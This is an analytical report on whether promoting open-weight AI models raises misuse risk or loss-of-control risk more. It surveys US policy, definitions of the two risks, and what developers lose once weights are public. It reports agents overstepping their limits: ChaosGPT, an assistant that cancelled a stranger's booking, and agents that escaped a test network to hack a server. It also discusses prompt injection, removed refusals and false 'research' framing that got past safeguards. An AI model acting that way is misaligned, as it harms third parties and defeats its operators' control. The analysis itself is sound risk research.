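# Open-weight AI models: is misuse or loss of control the larger risk of promoting them?

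## What open-weight models are and how the US government has promoted them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. Since July 2025 the United States government has encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and American businesses to use them. It wants startups to have a cheaper option than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and it wants American models to compete with the Chinese ones that now dominate the field. The policy is controversial because developers cannot recall weights after publishing them, and people may use a capable model to do harm, or the model may act against the wishes of the people running it.

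### Weights, safeguards and agents

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good, and the final weights are saved as a file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking permission.

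With a closed model, the file stays on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls. A ChatGPT user, for example, sends text to OpenAI and gets text back but never receives the model. Open-weight families include Muse Glimmer from Meta, Nemotron from Nvidia, and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In strict usage, a model is "open-source" only if its developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, so that outsiders can study or repeat how the model was made. The Allen Institute for AI does this with its OLMo models, but most open-weight developers don't. Officials and journalists often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. The distinction matters less in this report because a person who wants to run a model for a harmful purpose needs the weights and has little use for the training data.

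Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. It costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general abilities. Fine-tuning can add a skill or change how the model behaves. Companies can also use open-weight models to build closed products. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) describes how Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, based a proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

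Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some into the weights, so the model declines when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. Others work outside the model. A second program may read each request and block the ones about nerve agents, and the company can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Only the trained-in refusals remain when someone downloads the model, and fine-tuning can remove them.

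An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a booking system, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). That makes Airbnb the operator, the organisation that runs the model and sets its task. An operator that downloads the weights also takes on most of the supervision that a closed model's developer would share. Uren reports that the delivery company DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi, told congressional investigators that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic hashes. A hobbyist running the same model may not take these precautions.

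### What the Action Plan of July 2025 recommends

The US government was at first undecided about open weights. According to the newsletter Interconnects, President Biden's executive order on AI hardly mentioned them, except to require tests before release for all models, open-weight or not, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restrictions on open weights, and advised officials to keep watching for danger and be ready to act (Fortune, 2024).

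The Trump administration went further and asked for more open models. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published on 23 July 2025, lists actions for federal agencies to keep the country ahead in AI. About a page of it covers open-source and open-weight models. The White House gives practical reasons for wanting them: startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. Its strategic reason is that open models could become world standards in parts of business and research, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values". The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", but says that "the Federal government should create a supportive environment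 for open models".

The recommendations are milder than this language, and most concern the supply of computing power. A company that wants to train a large model must often sign a long contract with a giant cloud provider, which few startups or universities can afford. The White House wants agencies to help build a financial market for computing time, with spot and forward sales like those for commodities. It also wants technology companies to share more computing power, models, data and software with researchers through the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation programme that is still a pilot, and it wants a lasting organisation to run that programme. These measures would make it easier to train models that could then be published. But the White House does not require the beneficiaries to publish anything, so a startup could buy the cheaper computing time and keep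 its model closed.

The White House directly promotes adoption in only one recommendation, which is for the NTIA to convene interested parties to "help drive adoption" of open models by small and medium-sized businesses. The research programme also helps adoption somewhat, since academics would use existing models as well as train new ones. The remaining recommendation, a new national plan for AI research, does not specifically favour release or adoption.

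Releasing open-weight models and promoting their adoption plausibly create different risks. A new release reaches everyone with the hardware to run it, including people no government programme is meant to reach. A campaign for adoption among small firms gives would-be attackers little that they could not already download, but it puts more agents to work in companies without a security team.

The White House mentions no risks in its passage on open-weight models. About eighteen pages later, it writes that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks" in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, test for these risks together with the developers. A separate passage on biosecurity covers "malicious actors" who might use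 AI to synthesise pathogens, and the main remedy is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. Neither passage mentions open weights. The closest the White House comes to linking them to these risks is a remark that the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It does not make the further argument that they are also a preview of what everyone will possess once an open-weight model catches up.

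These are all worries about misuse, meaning harm that a user intends. Misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue ends that neither its developer nor its operator intended, gets little attention. The White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that their behaviour is therefore hard to predict. It treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and recommends a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness.

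Misuse of American open models had already been reported when the plan came out. In its July 2025 coverage of the plan, Semafor mentioned reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama, Meta's partly open model, to develop military applications.

### The letter of July 2026 and the review framework of August

A year later, China had become the main argument for the policy. By then Moonshot had released Kimi K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) named it and Qwen among the advanced open models that worried Washington. In early July 2026, an unnamed senior White House official did not rule out executive action on Chinese open models. At the same briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke of "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor.

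Industry wanted to make sure that no such action would also affect American models. On 24 July a coalition published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Its signatories ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask policymakers not to treat all distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft.

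The letter's signatories acknowledge the dangers more openly than the Action Plan's passage on open-weight models does. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. The argument about defenders fits computer security, where the same model can be used to find a hole and patch it. The letter has nothing specific on biological weapons or on agents that escape their operators' control, and it isn't obvious that the argument applies to either.

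Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic declined to sign. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn publicly available information into biological weapons. On both sides, companies' positions match their commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to those who run models, while Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps closed. OpenAI fits this pattern less well, because The Straits Times counts its executives among the sceptics of open weights, yet its name is on the letter.

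Eleven days after the letter, the administration showed companies a framework for testing new models before release. The framework carries out an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, which lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before they come out. Makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them voluntarily. Open models from American companies would be exempt, according to sources for the *Wall Street Journal* report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Sources for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) said the exemption covered open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, because a voluntary scheme for American developers would not cover Moonshot anyway, as a lobbyist also told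 Axios.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, because the White House has not published the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that, as late as 13 October, it was unclear which models the framework covered. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that draws on the American press, says that open-weight models, though exempt now, could face review later if their capabilities advance sharply.

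Even so, the exemption may encourage release more than anything in the Action Plan does. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, and OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". If that is right, an American company with a model near the threshold can avoid a delay by publishing the weights. This is an odd incentive, because publishing the weights is the only form of release that nobody can undo.

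For now, few American open models are likely to be near the threshold. The relevant measure is the lead time, the number of months between a capability's appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the lead time at about four months for general capability as measured by benchmarks. The lead time could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a corporate network. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks, in which case the gap in real use is wider than the scores suggest.

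Still, a four-month lag is short. If the lag for hacking skill is about the same, a capability that leads the government to test a closed model in March could be available by July in an untested open-weight model that anyone can download.

### Backing American models and discouraging Chinese ones

The White House left open-weight AI off its 20 August list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). But its general support continued. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. Trump and Vice-President Vance had just pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal. They did so partly because they saw him as the protector of American open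 models, according to people familiar with the matter (Reuters, via The Straits Times).

US policy also concerns Chinese models. In November the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Straits Times describes this as a "name and shame" approach, and it was unclear whether the rule had much support inside the administration. The federal government has used a Chinese model itself, on a website where an Alibaba model let visitors search proposed regulations.

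Two House committees published a report on the same dependence that month. It includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, counted in tokens (the small units of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees think this may understate the true share, because the data leave out companies that run a model on their own machines. The figure could also overstate the share, because the data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the appeal is price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren finds the report vague about what exactly is dangerous about the Chinese models. He prefers its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models.

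Most recently, on 3 December, officials met the six companies that have signed the administration's voluntary accord on AI and agreed dates for carrying it out. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety, and to announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The last requirement is much closer to a worry about misalignment than anything in the Action Plan. The accord covers both closed and open developers, including Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights. An auditor at Meta can monitor the models Meta runs but not the copies other people have downloaded, which the White House's account of the meeting does not address. Congress may take up such gaps after January, when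 Democrats take control of both chambers, though Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), found it still unclear what form its work on AI would take.

### The question

Such promotion could raise the risk of catastrophe in two ways. People could use open-weight models to make weapons or mount attacks that would otherwise be beyond them, or agents running on such models could act against their operators' wishes without anyone managing to stop them. The question is which of these risks American promotion increases more. The comparison must count only the risk that promotion adds, because Chinese companies already publish capable weights and closed models carry dangers of their own. The answer may also differ between encouraging companies to release models and encouraging businesses to adopt them.

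## How misuse differs from loss of control, and what "matters more" can mean

Comparing the risks of misuse and loss of control requires first telling them apart, and some imaginable catastrophes are cases of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts the risks of AI into three groups: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are failures or unexpected, harmful behaviours of the system itself, while systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of AI through society. Loss of control is an extreme malfunction in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues note that the groups can overlap.

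The term "loss of control" now appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal and in a European Union code of practice. But Apollo Research complains in *All Governances Papers* that policymakers still have no shared, usable understanding of it. Definitions differ noticeably. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, for example, defines it as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse "undesired and unintended outcomes".

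The two definitions differ on who must have lost control. If a small business can't stop its agent but its cloud provider can, the business has lost control in the Institute's sense, but under Bengio and colleagues' definition someone still has it. The definitions also differ on intent. If nobody can stop an agent that does exactly the damage its maker wanted, the agent is out of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition. The Institute's wording seems to exclude this case, because the maker desired and intended the outcome.

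### Two questions that separate the risks

Misuse differs from loss of control mainly in whether the operator intended the harm and could still stop it.

| | The operator can still stop it | The operator can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator intended the harm** | Misuse | Misuse and loss of control |
| **The operator did not intend it** | Accident | Loss of control |

The right-hand column needs a qualification. Under the stricter definition, the one that matters for catastrophe, an event counts as loss of control only if other people can't stop it either, or could do so only with great difficulty. Once weights have been downloaded, the developer often can't step in, so if the operator loses control, it is more likely that nobody else can regain it.

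Control is also a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, classifies scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). If an agent deletes a company's files in a second and then halts, the harm is severe for the company but not persistent. An agent that keeps copying itself to new machines is persistent even if it has done little damage so far.

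Misalignment does not appear in the table because it is a tendency of a model, while misuse and loss of control are kinds of event. A misaligned model that nobody connects to anything may never hurt anyone. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would be possible if a system had the capabilities to undermine control, had a propensity to use them that way, and was deployed where it had the opportunity. The propensity can come from misalignment or from someone's instructions.

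### Hard cases

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, new open-source software for turning a language model into an agent, set up an agent called ChaosGPT. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to run continuously until it finished. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device from 1961. It then asked a second agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT's further prompts didn't change this, and it went back to searching Google. Its only outside effect was to post two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

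If the user meant the instructions seriously (they may have been joking), ChaosGPT was an attempt at misuse. It was not loss of control, because the user could close the program. OpenAI could have stopped it too, since the agent software sent its requests to GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's official service, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* explains. ChaosGPT was also not misaligned with its operator, because it followed the operator's orders as well as it could.

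If ChaosGPT had achieved global dominance and immortality, as its operator asked, it would presumably have been impossible to switch off, and the operator would have caused a loss of control deliberately. Bengio and colleagues recognize that an AI system could undermine human control because somebody designs or instructs it to. They mention malice as a motive, but also the belief that humans should have less control over AI, and the emotional attachments that lead some people to want restrictions removed for ethical reasons. Someone who sets an agent free out of sympathy intends no harm but can't stop what follows. That is loss of control without malice, and possibly without misalignment, if the agent behaved well until its operator told it to do as it liked. It is uncertain how common such motives are, or whether the people who have them could achieve what they want.

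A more ordinary criminal might build an agent that breaks into company networks, locks the files for ransom and copies itself to other networks. Suppose it reaches hospitals he never meant to attack, and he can't stop it. The damage to his chosen victims is misuse, and the spread to the hospitals is loss of control that began with misuse. The agent need not be misaligned, since it is following his instructions to spread and encrypt files, so better alignment with him would not have helped the hospitals. They would have been protected if the model had refused the job, which is why the ability to remove safeguards matters for loss of control as well as for misuse.

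When a careless firm runs a misaligned agent, the firm intends no harm and can usually still shut the agent down, so most such events are accidents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a small one. An Australian man had an AI assistant that booked his fitness classes. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. His request was harmless and he presumably did not want anyone removed, but nothing suggests that he had lost the ability to stop the assistant.

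Something similar happened to OpenAI, a much larger operator, in the summer of 2026. It was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, inside a restricted network. The agents got out onto the open internet and chained several security flaws to break into a server at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised such actions, and puts this incident and two others at Level 2 on the Institute's scale of loss-of-control risk. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* that nothing went rogue, because systems in ExploitGym are meant to get around network restrictions and hack servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

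Both descriptions fit the table's accident cell, because OpenAI did not set out to harm Hugging Face and the intrusion could be stopped. They differ on the cause. If Newport is right, an agent with no strange goals of its own can do serious unauthorised damage when its operator gives it a hacking task and an insecure container. That is a concern for open weights, because anyone can run them with as little containment as they like.

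Some cases of fine-tuning are also hard to classify. In some experiments, training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, has made it behave badly on unrelated requests. A user who does this by mistake has a misaligned model but has not yet caused harm or lost control. If he uses the model as an agent and it does damage, that is an accident if he can stop it and loss of control if he can't. If he trained the model on malicious code to get malware, he intended the malware but not the wider misalignment, so his misuse has also raised the chance of an accident he would not want.

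The question about intent also fails when the person with bad intentions is neither the operator nor a customer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in, say, a web page, and an agent that reads the page follows them. Bengio and colleagues discuss this in their chapter on reliability because the agent acts against its user's wishes. But the attacker intends the harm, and it makes sense to treat them as a user who has broken in. Prompt injection is therefore also misuse, of an agent that someone else was running for a legitimate purpose.

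These overlaps affect any comparison of the two risks. Counting the criminal's spreading agent under both headings counts one catastrophe twice, while counting it only as loss of control understates misuse. For choosing policies, it is probably best to count it as misuse, because an obedient model would have done the same damage. Loss of control then covers only the cases in which nobody wanted the harm. A different rule would probably produce a somewhat different ranking.

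### Total risk, marginal risk and severity

Even with the cases sorted, "matters more" is ambiguous. It could mean that one kind of catastrophe is more likely overall, but that overall likelihood includes dangers that promoting open-weight models doesn't affect.

The relevant quantity is marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define this as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Severity matters too, since risk combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. For each path to catastrophe, these can be put into a rough formula for what promotion contributes:

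$$\text{contribution} = p \times (r - b) \times s$$

Here $b$ is the chance of a catastrophe by that path over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, without the releases in question. The chance with those releases is $r$, so $r - b$ is the marginal risk of release. The severity of the catastrophe is $s$, and $p$ is the share of the releases that would not have happened without promotion.

Which risk matters more can depend heavily on what one measures. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than estimates, that release raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1.0% to 1.5% and the chance of catastrophic loss of control from 5.0% to 5.2%.

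| Invented example | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without release ($b$) | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Chance with release ($r$) | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Increase, in percentage points ($r - b$) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contribution at equal severity | 0.5 × $p$ | 0.2 × $p$ |
| Contribution if loss of control is five times as severe | 0.5 × $p$ | 1.0 × $p$ |

Loss of control is the larger total risk, at 5.2% against 1.5% for misuse, but release adds more to the risk of misuse: 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for loss of control. If loss of control would be five times as severe as misuse, release would add more expected harm through loss of control. The added harm would be equal if loss of control were 2.5 times as severe.

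So two people can agree on every probability and still rank the risks differently, because one is comparing the total size of each risk and the other is comparing how much open weights add to it. It may be true both that loss of control is the greatest danger from AI overall and that open weights mainly worsen misuse.

Bengio and colleagues record that some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misuse catastrophe would kill ten million people and loss of control would kill all eight billion. The severity ratio is then 800, and release would only have to raise the chance of loss of control by about 0.0006 percentage points to outweigh the 0.5 points it adds to the chance of misuse. No one can measure an increase that small, so a ranking by expected harm would depend almost entirely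 on how bad one thinks the worst case is, and the evidence about what open weights change would hardly matter. If an engineered pandemic could also kill nearly everyone, the severities would be closer and the probabilities would matter again. It therefore seems better to report the change in probability separately and add severity afterwards, so that readers can see how severity affects the ranking.

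The baseline $b$ rises as models are released. After one company publishes a capable model, the next company's model adds little to what people can already download. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable. In the invented example, ten releases that each added 0.5 points would take misuse from 1% to 6%, yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. Judging a policy of promotion therefore means comparing the whole series of releases it encourages with the series that would have happened anyway, including releases from China.

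The increase $r - b$ can also be negative if the outside scrutiny that the July letter's signatories praise lowers a risk more than release otherwise raises it.

### When promotion affects the two paths differently

If $p$ is the same for misuse and loss of control, it has no effect on the ranking. Dividing one contribution by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{p \times (r_M - b_M) \times s_M}{p \times (r_L - b_L) \times s_L} = \frac{(r_M - b_M) \times s_M}{(r_L - b_L) \times s_L}$$

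where $M$ stands for misuse and $L$ for loss of control. A small $p$ makes both contributions small, which matters for whether the policy is worth worrying about, but it leaves their order alone.

Arguably, however, $p$ is not the same for both risks. It should measure the share of the added *risk* that promotion causes, and counting releases only approximates this. The added risk of misuse depends mainly on the best model that a malicious person can obtain. The risk of accidents with agents also depends on how many agents are running and how carefully people run them.

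Availability matters so much for misuse because if an AI can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask it to. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* uses ChaosGPT to illustrate this "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each act alone, the most reckless of them decides for everyone. That person needs one copy of the weights and enough computing power to run it, which isn't much if they want only instructions and some help with laboratory mistakes. Their ability to do harm doesn't depend on how many businesses use the same model for routine work such as scheduling appointments.

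Promotion's effect on misuse therefore depends more on whether a release is more capable than existing open-weight models than on how many releases there are. If American companies publish only models that are no better than the latest Kimi or Qwen, malicious people gain almost nothing. If promotion leads to one release that is clearly better at something dangerous than any other open-weight model, that release could account for nearly all of the added risk until others catch up.

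Anthropic relied on the same reasoning in its July 2026 position on open weights. It named misuse and "serious alignment problems" as a single concern about powerful models, one that open weights may make worse. It argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about this concern, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That argument is persuasive for misuse but not for alignment problems, because a legitimate business is the sort of operator that would run a misaligned agent by accident. The same distinction applies to the opposite policy, the Action Plan's drive for adoption among small firms.

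With billions of agents acting for people, the consequences of every loophole they learn to exploit would multiply, as Axios puts it. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that each of $n$ agents has the same small chance $q$ of causing a serious uncontrolled event in a year, and that the agents fail independently of each other. The chance of at least one such event is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

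If $q$ is one in a million (another invented number), the chance is about 1% a year with 10,000 agents and about 9.5% with 100,000. If operators supervised their agents well enough to reduce $q$ tenfold, 100,000 agents would be about as safe as 10,000 badly supervised ones.

Unequal values of $p$ can then reverse the ranking. Suppose promotion causes 5% of the added misuse risk, because it rarely improves the best model that malicious people can get, and 20% of the added loss-of-control risk from agents. With the earlier increases of 0.5 and 0.2 points, promotion contributes 0.025 points to misuse and 0.04 to loss of control, so loss of control is the larger risk even at equal severity. With those increases and equal severity, this is true whenever promotion's share of the added loss-of-control risk is more than 2.5 times its share of the added misuse risk.

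The argument's main weakness is that many small accidents don't add up to a catastrophe. If a million agents each bumped someone off a waitlist, that would be a nuisance, but none of them would have escaped anyone's control. Like misuse, catastrophic loss of control may depend on the most capable model available and on whether a single reckless person gives it the means to do damage. Bengio and colleagues point to three features of an agent's environment: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what resources it can access and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has more opportunities to do damage than a customer service chatbot. If most new adoption consists of such chatbots, promoting open-weight models may add very little to the risk of catastrophe.

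The assumption that agents fail independently is also doubtful, because copies of one model have the same weights and may share a flaw. If they do, many copies could fail together, which is worse than the calculation suggests. If they don't, adding copies is fairly harmless.

The risk of misuse also depends on how widely models are used. Every deployed agent that reads web pages or email is a possible target for prompt injection, so attackers have more targets when more firms use agents. More people also write tools for popular models and share modified versions, some with the refusals removed. And if adoption earns money for American developers of open-weight models, they may train and publish better ones, in which case promoting adoption eventually affects availability too.

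Finally, the strength of the volume argument depends on what the new adopters were using before. A firm that replaces a closed model with an open-weight one may have as many agents as before, with one fewer company monitoring them. A firm that moves from Qwen to an American open-weight model already had no developer monitoring its agents, and the risk could rise or fall depending on which model behaves better. Only a firm that would otherwise have had no agents adds to the total. The price advantage of open weights suggests that there will be many such firms, but the share of each kind is an empirical question.

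## What developers can no longer do once weights are public

The developer of a closed model can refuse customers, filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it, correct its faults and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this to copies that businesses or criminals run on their own machines.

| Power the developer loses | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
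|---|---|---|
| Refusing a user | A banned customer can run a private copy | Small, since developers rarely ban ordinary businesses |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | A malicious user switches the filters off | Operators can keep filters, but have to install them |
| Monitoring use | Nobody sees an attack in preparation | Each operator sees only its own agents |
| Correcting a fault | Malicious users keep the faulty version | Careful operators update and careless ones may not |
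| Withdrawing the model | Existing copies stay in use | Nobody can stop every copy of a faulty agent at once |

Some of these powers pass to hosting companies, which rent open-weight models to customers and can choose to ban users and filter requests. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, that hosts should check customers who run models at scale with the safeguards removed. He also warns that a host in a permissive country could sell access to such a model to anyone with an account.

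### The five powers

Banning a user is almost purely a defence against misuse. Someone banned from ChatGPT can download gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and carry on. A developer would not ban a firm just because its agent is unreliable. The main exception is a person who wants to let an agent run without human control, whom the developer of a closed model might notice and cut off.

Filters are different because honest operators have a use for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable any filter that comes with an open-weight model. But such filters can still prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build into their products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.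 A business that wants its agent to behave well has no reason to switch them off, though it may not bother to set them up.

Attackers can also get past the filters on closed models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) says that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, so releasing the weights removes a barrier that was already imperfect. Still, the developer of a closed model can find those attempts among the requests it receives, which it can't do when someone runs a private copy.

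Losing the ability to monitor use probably matters more for loss of control than losing filters, because a rare fault is hard to recognise from the records of one firm that uses the model. Suppose an agent does something alarming in one task out of 50,000 (an invented rate). A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a month would see this about once in four years and might dismiss it as a glitch. A closed developer whose customers run ten million tasks a month could find about 200 cases a month if it looked for them. With an open-weight model, the same 200 cases could be spread across thousands of firms that have no reason to share their records.

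Researchers are working on partial substitutes, such as watermarks in the weights and statistical tests of whether one model descends from another. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting because they are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. They might let investigators identify which model an attacker used, but they would not let anyone see what thousands of private agents are doing.

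Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two powers with a pair of OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can take down the official download, which slows the spread, and can publish a safer replacement to make the old version obsolete sooner. Both measures work reasonably well on businesses, which generally want the better model, but do very little about someone who wants the old one because of its fault. A corrected release also doesn't fix the versions that other companies have already fine-tuned, so each company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights.

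Once weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and this does more than any other effect of release to turn an accident into loss of control. The developer of a closed model can cut off an agent's access to the model wherever the rest of the agent's software is running, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. If the operator of an open-weight agent can't shut it down, someone has to find the machine running the weights and get its owner to act.

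A developer can keep its powers a little longer by first offering a model as a service, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights later. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3, which it offered as a service from 16 July 2026 before publishing the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is probably too short to find a rare fault, though it is long enough to find an obvious one.

### What operators want from their agents

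The table's two columns differ mostly because of what users want. A malicious user wants the safeguards gone and will make some effort to remove them. Most operators want an agent that does its job, so they have no reason to undo any good behaviour the developer trained into it. Most copies of a well-aligned model will therefore probably stay well aligned, but the few people who want help with nerve agents will get a version that doesn't refuse, even if the published model does.

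Release therefore seems to raise the risk of misuse much more than the risk of loss of control, but operators can fail without meaning any harm. A small firm can easily tell whether its agent answers customers politely. Testing whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking takes far more skill, and the firm has little incentive to pay for this if the harm would fall on other people.

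Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more likely to behave harmfully, according to experiments that Casper and colleagues cite. This can happen with closed models too, since some of the experiments used the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. But a closed developer can inspect the training data and test the result, whereas with open weights the operator has to do this and may not know that the problem exists. Several other parties may also have had the model before the operator did. Any of them could have introduced a fault or deliberately planted a hidden behaviour, and it is harder to work out who was responsible.

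Outside scrutiny, which the July letter's signatories praise, makes up for some of this. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Such access should help them find misalignment in the published weights. It helps less with faults that come from one firm's fine-tuning or the tools that firm connects to the model, because the researchers never see those.

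Central supervision can also fail. OpenAI had all five powers over its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The fair comparison is between one company that has the means to notice and intervene but sometimes fails, and thousands of operators who mostly lack them.

### Models with their refusals removed

Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. The best recent numbers on how such models behave come from Tech Against Terrorism's pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Hadley described in July 2026.

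The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight. Their prompts covered 26 of the 152 ways the organisation thinks terrorists could misuse AI. Each prompt came with an openly harmful purpose, no stated purpose, or a claim to be doing research. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with refusals.

Across all the models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave more help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than the testers could gather with an automated web search. Two of the 27 models were versions that third parties had altered to remove refusals and posted on public repositories. These complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

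Two stripped models is a small sample, and compliance rates don't measure whether the answers are accurate. Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, so a stripped model might comply with every request but make more mistakes. Hadley also calls every number in the pilot a lower bound, because a persistent user would get more than one answer out of a model. This is reasonable for the standard models, but the compliance rate can't go any higher for a model that already complies with everything.

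A user could also get a good deal of help without stripping a model. When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research and left the technical content alone, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. A terrorist who is willing to lie therefore already gets help in about two cases out of five. The stripped models' rates are a little more than double that. The comparison is rough, since the averages cover different models, but it is fairer than comparing the stripped models with the 17 per cent rate for users who say they want to kill people.

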